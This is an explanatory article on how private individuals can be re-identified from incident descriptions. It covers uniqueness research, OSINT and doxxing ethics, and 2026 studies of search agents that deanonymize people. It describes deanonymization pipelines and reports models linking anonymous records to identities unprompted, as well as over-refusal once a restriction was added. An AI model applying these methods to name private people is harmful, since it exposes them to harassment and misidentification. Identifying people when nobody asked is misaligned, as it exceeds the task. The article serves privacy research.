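# Identifying private individuals from event descriptions with web search

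## How an incident can point to one person

Identifying a private individual from an event description means naming someone whom a request describes only by their part in an incident. A typical request is "Who was the cyclist hit on Main Street last Tuesday?" An event description like this one gives a role, a place and a time but no name. A private individual is someone who holds no public office and has not sought public attention, so the cyclist remains one even if the local paper wrote about her after the collision. Privacy researchers call going from the description to the name re-identification.

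People have always been able to identify someone involved in an incident by asking around or reading newspapers. A search-enabled assistant, which is a language model that can search the web and read the results before it answers, takes over most of that work. The user no longer needs to know which newspaper covers the town or spend an evening searching. The user may be a witness who wants to send flowers, a claims handler, or someone with a grudge who is friends with the driver, and all of them may type the same words.

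### Narrowing the candidate set

The candidate set is everyone who fits a description at a given stage of a search. Suppose a town of 60,000 people has 30 reported cyclist collisions in a year, each involving one cyclist, a different resident each time. Three of the collisions were on Main Street, and one of those was last Tuesday. The candidate set shrinks from 60,000 people to 30, then to three, then to one as the description adds the collision, the street and the day.

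| What the searcher knows | People who still fit (invented numbers) |
|---|---|
| The person lives in the town | 60,000 |
| A driver hit them while they were cycling this year | 30 |
| It happened on Main Street | 3 |
| It happened last Tuesday | 1 |

The collision narrows the set the most, by a factor of 2,000. The street narrows it by a further factor of ten and the day by three. If 30 collisions are scattered at random over a year, the chance that any of the other 29 fell on the same Tuesday is about 8 per cent, so "the cyclist hit last Tuesday" would usually identify the same woman without the street. Leaving one detail out of a description may therefore not protect the person it describes.

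Suppose the user has the day wrong, and the collision happened on Monday. Nobody fits both "Main Street" and "Tuesday", so the candidate set is empty. A careful searcher reports no match, but one who is set on finding a name loosens a condition. If the searcher drops the day, three cyclists fit, including the right one. If the searcher drops the street instead, the set contains only people who had a collision elsewhere in town on Tuesday. There is about an 8 per cent chance that such a person exists, and if so he will probably be the only one who fits. Naming him would be a misidentification, which means attaching an uninvolved person's name to an incident, and the searcher could not tell this from having only one candidate left. If the searcher accepts any street and any day in that week, the chance that some other cyclist fits rises to about 43 per cent.

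Mistakes of this size are easy to make. On a Thursday, "last Tuesday" can mean two days ago or nine.

### Uniqueness and identifiability

A description is unique when exactly one person fits it, whether or not anyone ever wrote that person's name down. Identifiability, in its everyday sense (data-protection statutes have their own tests), also requires a record that the searcher can reach and that links the incident to a name. If the police log mentions only "a woman in her thirties" and no reporter followed it up, the request about the cyclist describes one person, but the searcher can't find her name. If her brother starts a public fundraising page that mentions the crash, she becomes identifiable, although the description was already unique. Names can also be available when the description isn't unique. If the local paper named all three Main Street cyclists, a user who is unsure of the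 day gets three names, two of which belong to people who had no part in the incident.

Research on this distinction began with medical records. *Simple Demographics Often Identify People Uniquely* (Sweeney, 2000) used 1990 census figures to estimate that 87 per cent of people in the United States, or 216 million of 248 million, had a combination of ZIP code (the five-digit postal code), sex and date of birth that nobody else shared. The figure fell to 53 per cent when the ZIP code was replaced with the town, and to 18 per cent with the county. Sweeney uses the term quasi-identifier for a set of details that together fit only one person or a few people. No single detail has to be rare. In one of her sample tables of twelve patients, five are women and six are white, but only one is a white woman.

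The 87 per cent is probably too high for later years. In *Revisiting the Uniqueness of Simple Demographics in the US Population*, Golle repeated the estimate on the 2000 census and got 63 per cent. In *Only You, Your Doctor, and Many Others May Know* (2015), Sweeney recalls the calculation that first set her thinking: 365 birthdays, two sexes and about 78 years of life make 56,940 combinations, while an average ZIP code has about 25,000 people. If 25,000 people were distributed at random among those combinations, about 64 per cent would have one to themselves. This rough estimate is close to Golle's partly by luck, because ZIP codes vary greatly in population.

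None of these percentages reveals a name. To get names, Sweeney paid twenty dollars for the voter list of Cambridge, Massachusetts, which gave the name, address, birth date and sex of 54,805 voters. One of them was William Weld, then governor of the state. His combination of birth date, sex and ZIP code appeared only once on the voter list and only once in a set of medical data on state employees. Officials had removed the names from the medical data, but the voter list linked those three details to Weld, so the medical record had to be his.

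### Places and times

An event description usually includes a place and a time, but rarely a birth date. In *Unique in the Crowd*, de Montjoye, Hidalgo and colleagues (2013) measured how well place and time alone single people out. They used fifteen months of phone location data for 1.5 million people, with times recorded by the hour and locations only as precise as the network's antennas allowed. Four place-and-time points were enough to single out 95 per cent of the people. They also found that blurring the data helped little, since uniqueness falls roughly as the one-tenth power of the resolution. Making the data ten times coarser reduces uniqueness by only about a fifth.

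Phone traces seem to remain identifying even in a country-sized population, though the exact share of people who can be singled out depends on modelling. Other researchers had objected that a larger crowd contains more lookalikes, and one estimate put uniqueness at about 1 per cent among some 20 million people. In *The risk of re-identification remains high even in country-scale location datasets*, Farzanehfar, Houssiau and de Montjoye (2021) found that four points singled out 98 per cent of people in a dataset of one million, and two points 69 per cent. Their statistical model, extended to 60 million people, gives 93 per cent for four points. Without the model, they could derive only a lower bound, which is 22 per cent for four points and 87 per cent for five. They also applied the sceptics' method to a sample of 200,000 people from their own data. It predicted that two points would single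 out 30 per cent of the full million, but the measured share was about 70 per cent.

The request about the cyclist contains only one such point. In a phone dataset, a single point would match everyone who was near Main Street at that hour, perhaps thousands of people. The description still identifies the cyclist because it includes their role in the event, and a driver hit only one of the people who used the street that day. People in incident requests are identifiable mostly because the event is rare, and a private individual can do little about that.

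### Matching news stories to hospital records

*Matching Known Patients to Health Records in Washington State Data* (Sweeney, 2013) comes closest to the present problem because it starts from news reports of incidents. Sweeney searched a newspaper archive for 2011 stories about people in hospital and found 66. More than half of the people she drew from these stories had been in road crashes. She also bought Washington's file of 648,384 hospital stays in 2011 for $50. The file had no names or street addresses, but it included ZIP code, sex, age in months, hospital, month of discharge and diagnosis codes.

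She first looked up each person in a public-records service to get a date of birth and a ZIP code. She then translated the incident into likely diagnosis codes, using the codes for motor vehicle accidents for a motorcycle crash, for example. A program searched for hospital records that matched every detail. If it found none, it searched again with one detail dropped, then with two. She accepted a match only if exactly one record fitted.

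Of 81 people, 35 (43 per cent) matched a single record, ten matched two, eleven matched three or more, and 25 matched none. A reporter then telephoned some of the 35 and reached eight, all of whom confirmed the match. The summary of the 2015 article overstates this check by describing every match as verified by a third party.

One of Sweeney's examples is relevant to the user who misremembers the day. A news story reported that a man of 61 had crashed his motorcycle on a Saturday and gone to a certain hospital. The matching record is for a man of 60 at a different hospital, and Sweeney's worked example puts the crash on the Tuesday before. The wrong day didn't prevent the match because the hospital file let her date the admission only to within a month. The other differences didn't prevent it because the ZIP code, sex and type of injury still left one record after the program had dropped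 the age and the hospital. Loosening conditions is safe when plenty of independent details remain. The request about the cyclist has only three details, so dropping one can lead to the wrong person.

Such matching can be judged by its precision, the share of named people who are the right ones, and its recall, the share of all targets correctly named. If all 35 of Sweeney's matches were right, her recall was 43 per cent. Her precision is less certain. All eight of the matches the reporter checked were right, but even in a random sample that result is compatible with a true rate as low as about 69 per cent (a one-sided 95 per cent bound), and the reporter chose whom to call. Naming more people can also raise recall while lowering precision. If Sweeney had tossed a coin for each of the ten people with two matching records, and the right record had been in every pair, she could have expected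 five more correct matches and five wrong ones. Recall would have risen to 49 per cent and precision would have dropped to 89 per cent, with five people's names put on other patients' records.

Sweeney started with names printed in newspapers and looked for the matching medical records. Someone who asks about the cyclist knows about the incident but needs the name, so the 43 per cent does not estimate how often such a request succeeds. Recent experiments with search agents measure that more directly. Sweeney's count of how many people the stories named is more relevant here than the 43 per cent. The 66 stories mentioned 111 people and named 86 of them, or 77 per cent. Another story gave no names but printed the street address of a house fire, and Sweeney still counted the four residents as subjects. A searcher who had found the right story in these newspapers therefore usually had the name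 as well. The study covered only four news sources in one American state in 2011, and newsrooms elsewhere have different customs about naming people.

Matching a person to a record can also reveal more than the searcher was looking for. Ten of the 35 matched records mentioned conditions such as drug dependency or venereal disease, mostly for people who had been in road accidents. Washington State responded by limiting the full file to applicants who pass a review. Fewer people can now get the records, although the patients' injuries are as distinctive as before.

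### Facts that are public but scattered

Sweeney hired a temporary worker to try five cases that the program had missed. The worker was good with the internet but had no training in computing or medicine. She had two working days and solved all five. One story about a skydiving accident gave almost no identifying details, but other reports online gave the man's age and said he lived in another state, which was enough to pick out his record.

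Two days' work for five people is enough to deter most people who are merely curious. Practical obscurity is the protection a person has when facts about them are public but scattered and laborious to find. According to the Society of American Archivists, the term first appears in the U.S. Supreme Court's *U. S. Dept. of Justice v. Reporters Committee* (1989), a case about whether journalists could obtain the FBI's summary of one man's criminal record. The Court rejected the journalists' argument that he had almost no privacy left to lose because arrests and convictions are public events. It saw a "vast difference" between records that someone might find by searching courthouses, archives and police stations across the country and a computerised summary in one place. The ruling concerns a freedom-of-information statute and does not settle what a private searcher may do.

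In the same opinion, the U.S. Supreme Court discussed an earlier dispute over disciplinary summaries that the Air Force Academy had posted on 40 bulletin boards, usually without names. Former classmates might still recognise a cadet from the details. Identifiability depends on what the reader already knows, and the cyclist's neighbours may not need to search. For everyone else, an assistant makes little difference if her name is in the headline of the first story. It makes much more difference if identifying her requires connecting several minor pages that nobody would otherwise have read together, because the work involved was nearly all that protected her.

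Whether losing that protection wrongs her is a separate question, and one way to think about it is the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum's theory of contextual integrity, under which a flow of information is proper when it fits the norms of the setting it came from. The theory describes a flow by the person it concerns, the sender, the recipient, the kind of information and the terms on which it passes. An ambulance crew gives the cyclist's name to the hospital, and the police give it to the driver's insurer, on terms that everyone involved expects. An assistant that gives the same name to an unknown person changes the recipient and drops those terms. One objection is that a newspaper prints a name for anybody to read, so repeating it breaks no norm. That objection is weaker five years after the crash than the next morning, and weaker if the assistant gives a home address along with the name.

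## How investigators, doxxers and assistants get from an incident to a name

Journalists and human-rights investigators try to get from an incident to a name to show who was responsible for a crime, while doxxers want to expose someone by publishing or passing on their identity or private details without consent, often so that others can harass them. Until they have a name, both groups work in much the same way. They rely on open-source intelligence (OSINT), the practice of collecting and comparing publicly available material to find things out.

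### From the incident to the name

The searcher begins by finding a record of the incident, such as a news story, a police notice or a neighbour's post, and can use it to correct details the user misremembers, such as the day it happened. The searcher may also find a record of a different incident. Many towns have a Main Street, for example, and a searcher who starts from a story about the wrong town may name a stranger even if every later step is careful. The *Berkeley Protocol on Digital Open Source Investigations* (2020), a manual by the UN human rights office and the University of California, Berkeley, for people who investigate international crimes, notes that search results also vary with the search engine, the wording, the searcher's location and earlier searches. Two people with the same question may therefore start from different stories.

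The searcher then collects the details the reports include, such as age, neighbourhood, employer and injuries. Suppose the local paper withholds the cyclist's name but prints that she is 34, lives in the north of the town and works at the hospital. Of the town's 60,000 people, about 30,000 are women, and about 375 of those are 34 if ages are spread evenly over 80 years. If one in ten of them lives in the north, 38 remain, and if one in twenty of those works at the hospital, about two remain. OHCHR calls this the mosaic effect, in which pieces of public data that identify nobody separately can identify someone together.

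A wrong detail does more damage than a missing one. If the cyclist is really 35, the searcher still ends up with about two women, neither of whom is the cyclist. The same age in three newspapers is weak confirmation, because all three may have copied one police statement. OHCHR lists such circular reporting among the things that make online information look better supported than it is.

The name usually comes from a second source, such as a relative's post, a fundraiser or a court notice. The match is more reliable when that source mentions the incident itself, as a fundraiser that refers to the crash on Main Street does. A staff page that shows a woman in her thirties at the hospital matches only the description, and it would look the same if her colleague had been on the bicycle. The searcher can also get a person's role wrong. A court notice about the collision will probably name the driver,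 and the most prominent name on the fundraiser may be that of the brother who set it up.

OHCHR warns investigators that people with poor access to phones and the internet leave fewer traces online, which skews search results. If only one of the two women at the hospital has a public profile, the searcher will find her, whether or not she is the cyclist.

The searcher should confirm the name with evidence that played no part in the search before relying on it. The woman's job confirms nothing if the searcher found her through it. Suppose two women remain, each equally likely to be the cyclist. A clue that would certainly fit the cyclist, and has a one in twenty chance of fitting the other woman, raises the probability for the woman it fits from 50 to 95 per cent. A clue with a nine in ten chance of fitting the other woman raises it only to 53 per cent, though it may still feel like confirmation.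 OHCHR recommends keeping several hypotheses open and checking who published the item, whether anyone has altered the file, and whether the content agrees with outside information. Confirmation is the easiest stage to skip because the searcher already has an answer.

Doxxers go further and use the name to search for an address, a workplace or the names of family members. These details let people find the cyclist, but they don't help establish who was on the bicycle. The address can be wrong even when the name is right, because another woman may share the name or the cyclist may have moved. People looking for her may then go to someone else's home.

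### Four starting points

How much of this work a searcher has to do depends on what others have published about the person.

| Starting point | What the searcher still has to do | Likely mistake |
|---|---|---|
| The press named her | Find the right story | Using a story about another collision |
| The press named her and later removed the name | Find a surviving copy | Reviving a name that the paper withdrew as wrong |
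| No report named her, but the details identify her | Go through every stage | Settling on someone else who fits |
| Nobody reported the incident | Find some other trace, if one exists | Substituting a similar incident that someone did report |

If the press named the cyclist, as the newspapers in Sweeney's study usually named the people in their stories, a searcher can find the name on a single page. The story's age then matters, as does whether the searcher goes on to look for an address.

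Removing a name from one page does not remove it from copies that others have made. OHCHR advises investigators to speak of the "first copy found online", because the original may be gone, and to save early whatever looks likely to disappear. Saving early makes sense for a video of an atrocity, which a platform may delete for being too graphic. But a local paper may have removed a name for the person's sake, because the name was wrong, the prosecutor had dropped the charges, or the person asked. A searcher can't tell from a surviving copy why the name was removed, and may repeat an error that the paper has already corrected.

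When the reports give details but no name, the searcher needs every stage and could make a mistake at any of them. This is also the case in which a quick search most reduces the cyclist's practical obscurity.

An unreported incident may be as small as an argument in a car park, and the user's account may be the only evidence that it happened. A careful search will often find nothing, and "nothing found" is then the correct answer. If the searcher identifies someone through a witness's post, the answer may be the first written link between that person's name and the argument.

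A searcher can't tell at the start which of these four situations applies, because the request about the cyclist reads the same in all of them. By the time the search results make that clear, they may already have revealed the name.

### What professional investigators do differently

An investigator and a doxxer can use the same technique. *Notes from the Digital Field* (2023), by the open-source investigative collective Bellingcat, opens with a composite example from the collective's own work. A video shows a Russian convoy in occupied Ukraine, and the investigators find that a civilian filmed it from inside an apartment. Publishing the exact location would help prove that the video is genuine, but it would also show the occupying forces where the person who filmed it lives.

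Professional work differs from doxxing in its purpose, its checking, its treatment of the people concerned and how the decision to publish is made. OHCHR asks investigators to collect information only if they can state a purpose for it, need it for that purpose, and keep the collection proportionate. Bellingcat's *Principles for Data Collection* (2020) requires that information serve an investigative purpose and the public interest before anyone uses it. *Guidelines for Public Interest OSINT Investigations* (2023), by a working group of OSINT practitioners, distinguishes the public interest from whatever the public is interested in. By these standards there is no reason to look for the cyclist, since she did nothing wrong and her name would expose no wrongdoing. A driver who fled the scene is a harder case. Exposing wrongdoing is a recognised purpose, but finding him is also the job of the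 police, and a wrong name would accuse an innocent person of a crime.

OHCHR divides an investigation into six phases: online inquiry, preliminary assessment, collection, preservation, verification and investigative analysis. Doxxers have no equivalent of preliminary assessment, in which the investigator asks, before saving a page, whether it is relevant, whether it seems reliable and whether collecting it would violate someone's privacy. An investigator who follows this advice may find a page with the cyclist's name and decide not to save it.

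Professionals also expect others to check their work. The practitioners' *Guidelines for Public Interest OSINT Investigations* recommend grading confidence in each finding, asking peers to look for other explanations, and reviewing the final text for privacy. Under Bellingcat's *Editorial Standards & Practices*, fellow researchers review an article before editing, and the organisation marks later corrections at the bottom of the page. OHCHR is especially cautious about identifying people from physical features in images, and warns that untrained people who try it can be inaccurate and prejudicial.

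Consent does not neatly separate the two practices. OHCHR says investigators should include personally identifying information in their analyses only with the consent of the people involved and for a direct investigative purpose. Taken literally, this would let a suspected war criminal stop investigators from naming him, so it suits victims and bystanders better than suspects. Bellingcat does not ask the people it accuses for consent, but it promises them a right of reply and reasonable time to use it, with exceptions for people it cannot contact. For people it does not accuse, it tells researchers to publish no private details without a fully justifiable public interest, to take care not to expose relatives, and to consider the effect on people who have suffered in accidents, such as the cyclist.

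Whether to publish is a separate decision. Bellingcat has an ethics committee of staff members that meets whenever a colleague faces a dilemma. The committee discusses the possible outcomes until it reaches a consensus, then logs the decision as a precedent. One Bellingcat researcher investigates public figures she suspects of corruption. To establish links, she sometimes collects information on their relatives, including some who have done nothing wrong. Readers expect to see how she made each link, but showing this would expose the relatives. Researchers sometimes have to publish less than they would like, or nothing.

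These documents describe what organisations undertake to do, but don't show how often they do it. Even work done for a good purpose can leave ethical doubts. An independent researcher told Bellingcat that in 2022 she had helped to compile the personal details of Russian soldiers, as a record of who might have taken part in war crimes. She still wonders whether it was ethical, since many of the men probably had little choice about serving. *Ethical Considerations for Open-Source Investigations into International Crimes* sets out safety, accuracy and dignity as values for every open-source investigator, whatever their profession. Even someone without a newsroom or an ethics committee can at least ask whether a name is right and who might get hurt.

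### Doxxing and the human flesh search

Douglas, in *Doxing* (2016), defines doxxing as a third party intentionally publishing someone's personal information on the internet, often to humiliate, threaten, intimidate or punish them. He distinguishes three forms. Deanonymising doxxing reveals who an anonymous person is. Targeting doxxing reveals usually private or obscure details of someone's circumstances, such as where they live. Delegitimising doxxing reveals intimate information that damages someone's credibility. Naming the cyclist online would be deanonymising, and adding her address would be targeting.

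A reason for one form of doxxing may not justify another. *Doxing as Audience Vigilantism against Hate Speech* offers a limited defence of doxxing people who engage in hate speech, but that defence does not cover every kind of personal information. Someone might reasonably argue that voters should know who runs an abusive anonymous account, but it is much harder to see why they need that person's home address.

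Evidence about how doxxers work is thin. The scoping review *Doxxing* treats Douglas's classification as the most sophisticated available and, judging by its percentages, covers only 13 studies, three of them purely theoretical. More recently, people in mainland China described their own experiences of doxxing in *When Privacy Becomes a Weapon* (2026). Doxxers most often exposed real names, phone numbers, home addresses, ID numbers, and schools or workplaces. Most were ordinary people, including strangers from comment sections, classmates, former partners, customers and colleagues. Small things could provoke them. One participant had commented on a basketball game, and another had said that a celebrity looked better in a historical costume than in modern clothes. A third said that a business rival published his parents' contact details and that strangers then repeatedly phoned to harass the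 family.

These accounts come from victims, so they can't show how common doxxing is or how often an attempt fails. They do suggest that many doxxers need very little searching, since a former partner already knows the name and address, and a colleague knows the workplace. Mainly strangers need to work from an incident to a name, and for a long time those who tried did best by working together.

In China, this kind of collective effort is called a human flesh search. Users of the Mop forum coined the term in 2001 for a search carried out by people instead of a computer, and it later came to mean a search for people as well. Someone posts a request, and others contribute whatever they have, perhaps because they recognise a street or have a friend at the right school. Contributors often draw on personal knowledge, and sometimes on records they had no right to open, so the quality of the results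 varies. Professional norms are stricter. OHCHR does not count information as open-source if an investigator obtains it by contacting other internet users, and it rules out using false identities to access restricted accounts.

Crowds can check claims well when everyone can see the evidence. In 2007 a man in Shaanxi province claimed to have photographed a wild South China tiger, which scientists had long thought extinct in the wild. Internet users who knew about zoology, botany, photography and geometry examined the pictures, and one of them traced the tiger to a printed New Year's picture, which anyone could then compare with the photographs.

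The identification of a person can rarely be tested so clearly. In 2013, witnesses in Ürümqi saw a driver spit on an elderly homeless person and noted the first few digits of the number plate. After a short item on local radio, internet users named a part-time taxi driver within hours, and he then faced harassing calls and blackmail. A plate with two digits missing fits up to 100 cars, so the crowd needed another reason to choose one of them. A newsroom editor would ask how good that reason was, but nobody in a crowd is responsible for checking it.

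Some of these searches expose abuses of power. In 2010 a drunk student drove into two people at Hebei University, killing one, and reportedly dared bystanders to sue him because of who his father was. Internet users identified him as the son of a deputy director of the local public security bureau. Whether he would escape punishment was plausibly a matter of public interest. But the same crowd will also use the same methods to pursue someone for a rude gesture or an unpopular opinion.

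### What a search-enabled assistant changes

With an assistant, a user can start the whole process with a single sentence. The assistant can find the story about the cyclist, take her age and neighbourhood from it, search again with those details and compare the results before it answers. The user needs neither the two days nor the skill of Sweeney's temporary worker, and may not realise that the answer took several steps. Experiments are needed to measure how often assistants reach the right name, but trying takes little effort even with an unreliable one.

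Professional investigators have set points at which someone asks whether to continue. Doxxers have no such rule, but the work takes time, and an angry person may calm down or lose interest halfway through. An assistant goes straight from finding a name to adding an address unless the developer has built in a stop. Retrieval exposure occurs when a person's name appears in the assistant's search results, whether or not the answer states it. A page that gives the cyclist's name may also give her street, so the assistant can have her address before anyone has decided to look for it.

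An investigator also knows why they are looking. The practitioners' *Guidelines for Public Interest OSINT Investigations* recommend a written statement of the public interest in every investigation. An assistant has only the user's message, and the witness who wants to give flowers may send the same message as the driver's friend who wants revenge.

By Douglas's definition, an assistant that names the cyclist to one user has not doxxed her, because it has released nothing to the public. But it has done the research, and the user can then post the name. In older doxxing cases, whoever did the research usually knew what it was for. An assistant may supply the name and have no part in publishing it, so a developer who only looks for public posts will miss most of the assistant's contribution.

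The user could have found her name without help if the first story about the collision gave it, but that is much less likely if no report named her. If the assistant's search picks out the wrong person, its help can lead to a false accusation that a user who gave up after ten minutes would not have made.

An assistant could also do better than a crowd. It does not have to defend a name it has already announced, and a developer can have it check the date, look for a second person who fits, and report when it finds no match. It can also describe the collision without giving the name. Testing is needed to show whether current assistants behave this way. Bellingcat lets its researchers use generative AI for some tasks, but only if they tell an editor early on and a human employee verifies every result. A user at home has no editor and can check the name only by reading the pages the assistant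 found.

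## How well search agents find the right name

In 2026 several research groups measured how often a language model with web search can identify an unnamed person. In the studies described here, researchers gave the models a long interview, a summary of someone's posts or three weeks of location data. These all contain far more detail than a request about a single incident like the cyclist's, such as "hit on Main Street last Tuesday". The results show which parts of a search agents handle well and what makes them fail, but not how often they succeed with incident requests.

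### Interviews with scientists

In December 2025 the AI company Anthropic published 1,250 transcripts in which an AI interviewer asked professionals how they use AI at work. The company had redacted some details. The interviewees included 125 scientists, whose interviews opened with a question about a recent research project.

Li (2026), in *Agentic LLMs as Powerful Deanonymizers*, used a model to pick out the 24 scientists' transcripts that discussed a published work. An agent with web search then looked for publications that matched each project and rated its confidence in each match on a five-step scale. Li repeated the search until no new "very high" ratings appeared. Seven transcripts received that rating. Li compared them with the publications and accepted six of the matches, or 25 per cent of the 24 transcripts. The seventh project was probably still under review, and the agent had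 found earlier papers by some of the same authors.

Li linked six interview transcripts to publications, but only some of these matches singled out one person. A thesis has one author, so it identifies the interviewee, but a paper with five authors leaves five candidates. Each attempt took about four minutes and cost less than fifty cents.

Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026), in *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, ran a similar test on 33 of the scientists, all of whom had talked about past research. Their agent proposed a name for 11 of them. The researchers judged nine of the names correct and rejected two because the transcript contradicted the named person's academic profile. That makes recall 27 per cent and precision 82 per cent, although with only 11 names the true precision could be between about 48 and 98 per cent. Neither Li nor Lermen and colleagues had a list of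 the interviewees' names, so a wrong but convincing match would have counted as correct.

Repeating a search can expose some of these matches. Wen and Li (2026), in *AGENTDOXX*, ran an agent over all 1,250 transcripts and got a high-confidence answer for 124. In 60 of those the agent had found only Anthropic's dataset, and in three it had found a business. A second run on the 60 found names for 11 of them, which brought the number of transcripts with a named person to 72. Wen and Li then repeated each search up to four times and kept a name only if it came up in at least three runs, which left 42 of the 72. Searching only for published works that matched an interview, without asking for the interviewee, added one more, for a total of 43, or 3.4 per cent of the interviews. The first name an agent gives may be right even if later runs give a different one, but a user who searches only once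 won't know that the name changes.

### People behind online accounts

Lermen and colleagues tested an agent on people who had already identified themselves, so that its answers could be checked. These were 338 users of Hacker News, a technology discussion site, whose profiles linked to their pages on LinkedIn, where people list their jobs under their own names. A model summarised each user's posts and removed names, web links, usernames and anything else that directly identified the user. The agent then searched the web using the remaining details, such as institutions, places, interests and the names of colleagues. They did the same with two small groups of Reddit users.

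| Whose words the agent started from | People | Right name | Wrong name | No name |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scientists in Anthropic's interviews | 33 | 9 | 2 | 22 |
| Hacker News users | 338 | 226 | 25 | 86 |
| Reddit users in academic forums | 25 | 13 | 5 | 7 |
| Reddit users asking for career advice | 36 | 9 | 1 | 26 |

The agent correctly named two thirds of the Hacker News users, at a cost of one to four dollars each, but only a quarter of the people who wanted career advice. Lermen and colleagues think this is because many career posts discuss software jobs in general terms without mentioning an employer or a project. They also warn that people who link to their own LinkedIn page have made little effort to hide, so the Hacker News figure is probably too high for users who want to stay anonymous. (The published counts for Hacker News don't account for one user.)

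For larger experiments they replaced the web with a fixed pool of candidate profiles and divided the work into four stages:

1. **Extract.** A model reads someone's posts and lists what they reveal, such as a city, a profession or a hobby.
2. **Search.** Software converts each list into a series of numbers, called an embedding, so that similar lists get similar numbers. It then retrieves the nearest candidates, 15 or 100 of them depending on the experiment.
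3. **Reason.** A model reads this shortlist and picks the best match. In some experiments a stronger model then checks the choice.
4. **Calibrate.** A model scores how likely each match is to be right, and the researchers discard matches below a threshold. Raising the threshold trades recall for precision.

The best-known result from this method is a recall of up to 68 per cent at 90 per cent precision. This measures matching within a closed pool that always contained the right answer, not naming people through web search. Starting from LinkedIn profiles, Lermen and colleagues found 68 per cent of the same people's Hacker News accounts among 1,000 candidates and 55 per cent among 89,000. They also split Reddit users' histories into two parts, a year apart, and matched 67 per cent correctly. At 99 per cent precision, the reason stage, in which a model reads the shortlist, raised recall on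 the LinkedIn task from 4 per cent with embeddings alone to 45 per cent.

Users who gave more detail were also easier to match. In another test, Lermen and colleagues compared what 9,781 Reddit users had written about films in one forum with what they had written in others. At 90 per cent precision, the method matched 3 per cent of users who had mentioned only one film in both places and 48 per cent of those who had mentioned ten or more.

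### When there is nobody to find

In most of these pool experiments every target was present. In practice the person may have left no trace, and an agent that gives a name anyway must be wrong. Lermen and colleagues show how this affects precision. Let *f* be the share of targets who are findable, *r* the share of findable targets whom the agent names correctly, *w* the share of findable targets to whom it gives a wrong name, and *u* the share of unfindable targets to whom it gives any name at all. Then

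precision = *f·r* / (*f·r* + *f·w* + (1 − *f*)·*u*).

Suppose an agent correctly names half of the findable targets and gives a wrong name for 5 per cent of targets, whether or not they are findable. If everyone is findable, 91 per cent of the names it gives are right. This falls to 83 per cent if half are findable and 50 per cent if one in ten is, even though the agent behaves the same way in each case. Precision measured on people with a large online presence can therefore be far too high an estimate for people who are harder to find, such as witnesses to an argument in a car park.

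Lermen and colleagues estimate that, with a strict threshold, their method would still find about 9 per cent of findable targets at 90 per cent precision even if only one target in 10,000 were findable. Their test was too small to support this. The estimate requires that none of the roughly 5,000 profiles without a match received a false one, but that result is also compatible with a true rate of false matches of up to 0.06 per cent. At 0.06 per cent, fewer than 2 per cent of the names would be right.

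### Identification that nobody asked for

A model may also identify someone during a task that doesn't call for it. In *From Weak Cues to Real Identities*, Ko, Jeong and colleagues (2026) gave models two tables of ten records each, one that identified people and one that did not. Exactly one person appeared in both. In some pairs of tables, the shared details were personal habits, such as how often a customer asked for refunds. In others, they were places and times, such as entries to a restricted area, and the rest had both kinds.

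The researchers used the same tables with three kinds of request: an ordinary analytical question, a request for anyone who appeared in both tables, and a request for a particular person's record in the anonymous table. The percentages below are for the place-and-time tables, and each is based on 20 pairs.

| What the user asked for | o4-mini | GPT-5 | Claude 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| An ordinary analysis | 25% | 25% | 70% |
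| Anyone who appears in both tables | 40% | 90% | 85% |
| A particular person's record | 60% | 65% | 95% |

Claude 4.5, an Anthropic model, linked the two records in 70 per cent of cases where nobody had asked it to. A request to summarise the week's road collisions could therefore also lead to the cyclist's name, even if nothing in the user's message suggested an intent to identify her.

OpenAI's GPT-5 did worse when the user specified a person, mostly because it refused a quarter of those requests. It refused none of the place-and-time requests that specified nobody. Ko and colleagues suspect it refused because requests that combine a particular person with places and times resemble surveillance. If so, a request like the one about the cyclist may get less caution than it should because it contains no name.

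Ko and colleagues then added a system prompt, a standing instruction that the model receives before the user's message, telling the models not to link anonymous records to people. Averaged over all three kinds of table, linking during ordinary analysis fell to 7 per cent or less for every model, but task completion also fell by between 5 and 10 percentage points. Completion fell much more when the user asked for a particular person, though the drop varied by model. Claude 4.5 went from completing 99 per cent of these tasks to 45 per cent, which the researchers describe as over-refusal, while GPT-5 went only from 87 to 82 per cent.

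The models had no web access in these tests, but in three smaller exercises Ko and colleagues let an agent built on Google's Gemini search the web. In one, they gave it 40 search histories that AOL had published in 2006 without users' names, chosen because the same places, jobs or interests kept recurring in them, and confirmed ten identities. In the other two, they confirmed the identities of six of the scientists in Anthropic's dataset and of one user from 30 chat conversations recorded within a group of at most 12 people. These counts are not success rates, because nobody knows how many of the people were findable.

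Ko and colleagues also repeated a well-known experiment on film ratings, again without web access. They took two ratings from one of 1,000 Netflix users, changed the dates by up to three weeks and some of the scores by a star, and asked GPT-5 which user they came from. It chose correctly 79 per cent of the time, compared with 56 to 60 per cent for the older statistical method. Two films had helped little in the Reddit test but were enough here, because the ratings came from the same record that the model had to find.

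### From a place and a time to a name

The closest test to "place plus time" is *Agentic AI-Powered Re-Identification*, in which Thees, Müller and Templ (2026) started from location data. They recruited 43 volunteers in Switzerland and simulated three weeks of phone locations around each person's real home and, if they had one, workplace. They added invented leisure stops, as well as gaps and errors like those they had seen in a commercial dataset.

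Their agent follows a fixed series of steps and stops at any step where the evidence is too weak. It treats the phone's usual location at night as the home and its usual location on weekdays as the workplace, and converts both to addresses. It then consults the Swiss register of buildings. A detached house can lead to one household, whereas a large block of flats may end the search. If the search continues, the agent looks for candidates in public directories and then for independent confirmation of the best candidate.

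The agent correctly named 18 of the 43 participants (42 per cent) and gave a wrong name for one other. Its precision was therefore 95 per cent, though with only 19 names the true figure could be as low as about 74 per cent. The researchers had also searched by hand and judged that 25 participants were fully identifiable from public sources, and the agent found 72 per cent of those. An average attempt cost $2.24 and took 17 minutes without human help. Thees and colleagues mention a 2007 study in which John Krumm named about 5 per cent of 172 drivers from their location data with a single look-up in a telephone directory.

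The agent failed to name seven identifiable people. It narrowed two of them down to the right household. For two others, it found the right name but withheld it because it couldn't confirm the workplace or because the address was a building with several homes. Another sixteen participants could not be identified even by hand, although each trace pointed to a home. The agent correctly stopped without giving a name for 14, named the wrong person for one and chose the wrong household for another.

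An incident gives a searcher much less information. The cyclist was on Main Street once, and that doesn't reveal where she lives. But in the last part of the search in both cases, an agent has a few facts about a person and needs a public page that links those facts to a name.

### AgentDoxx

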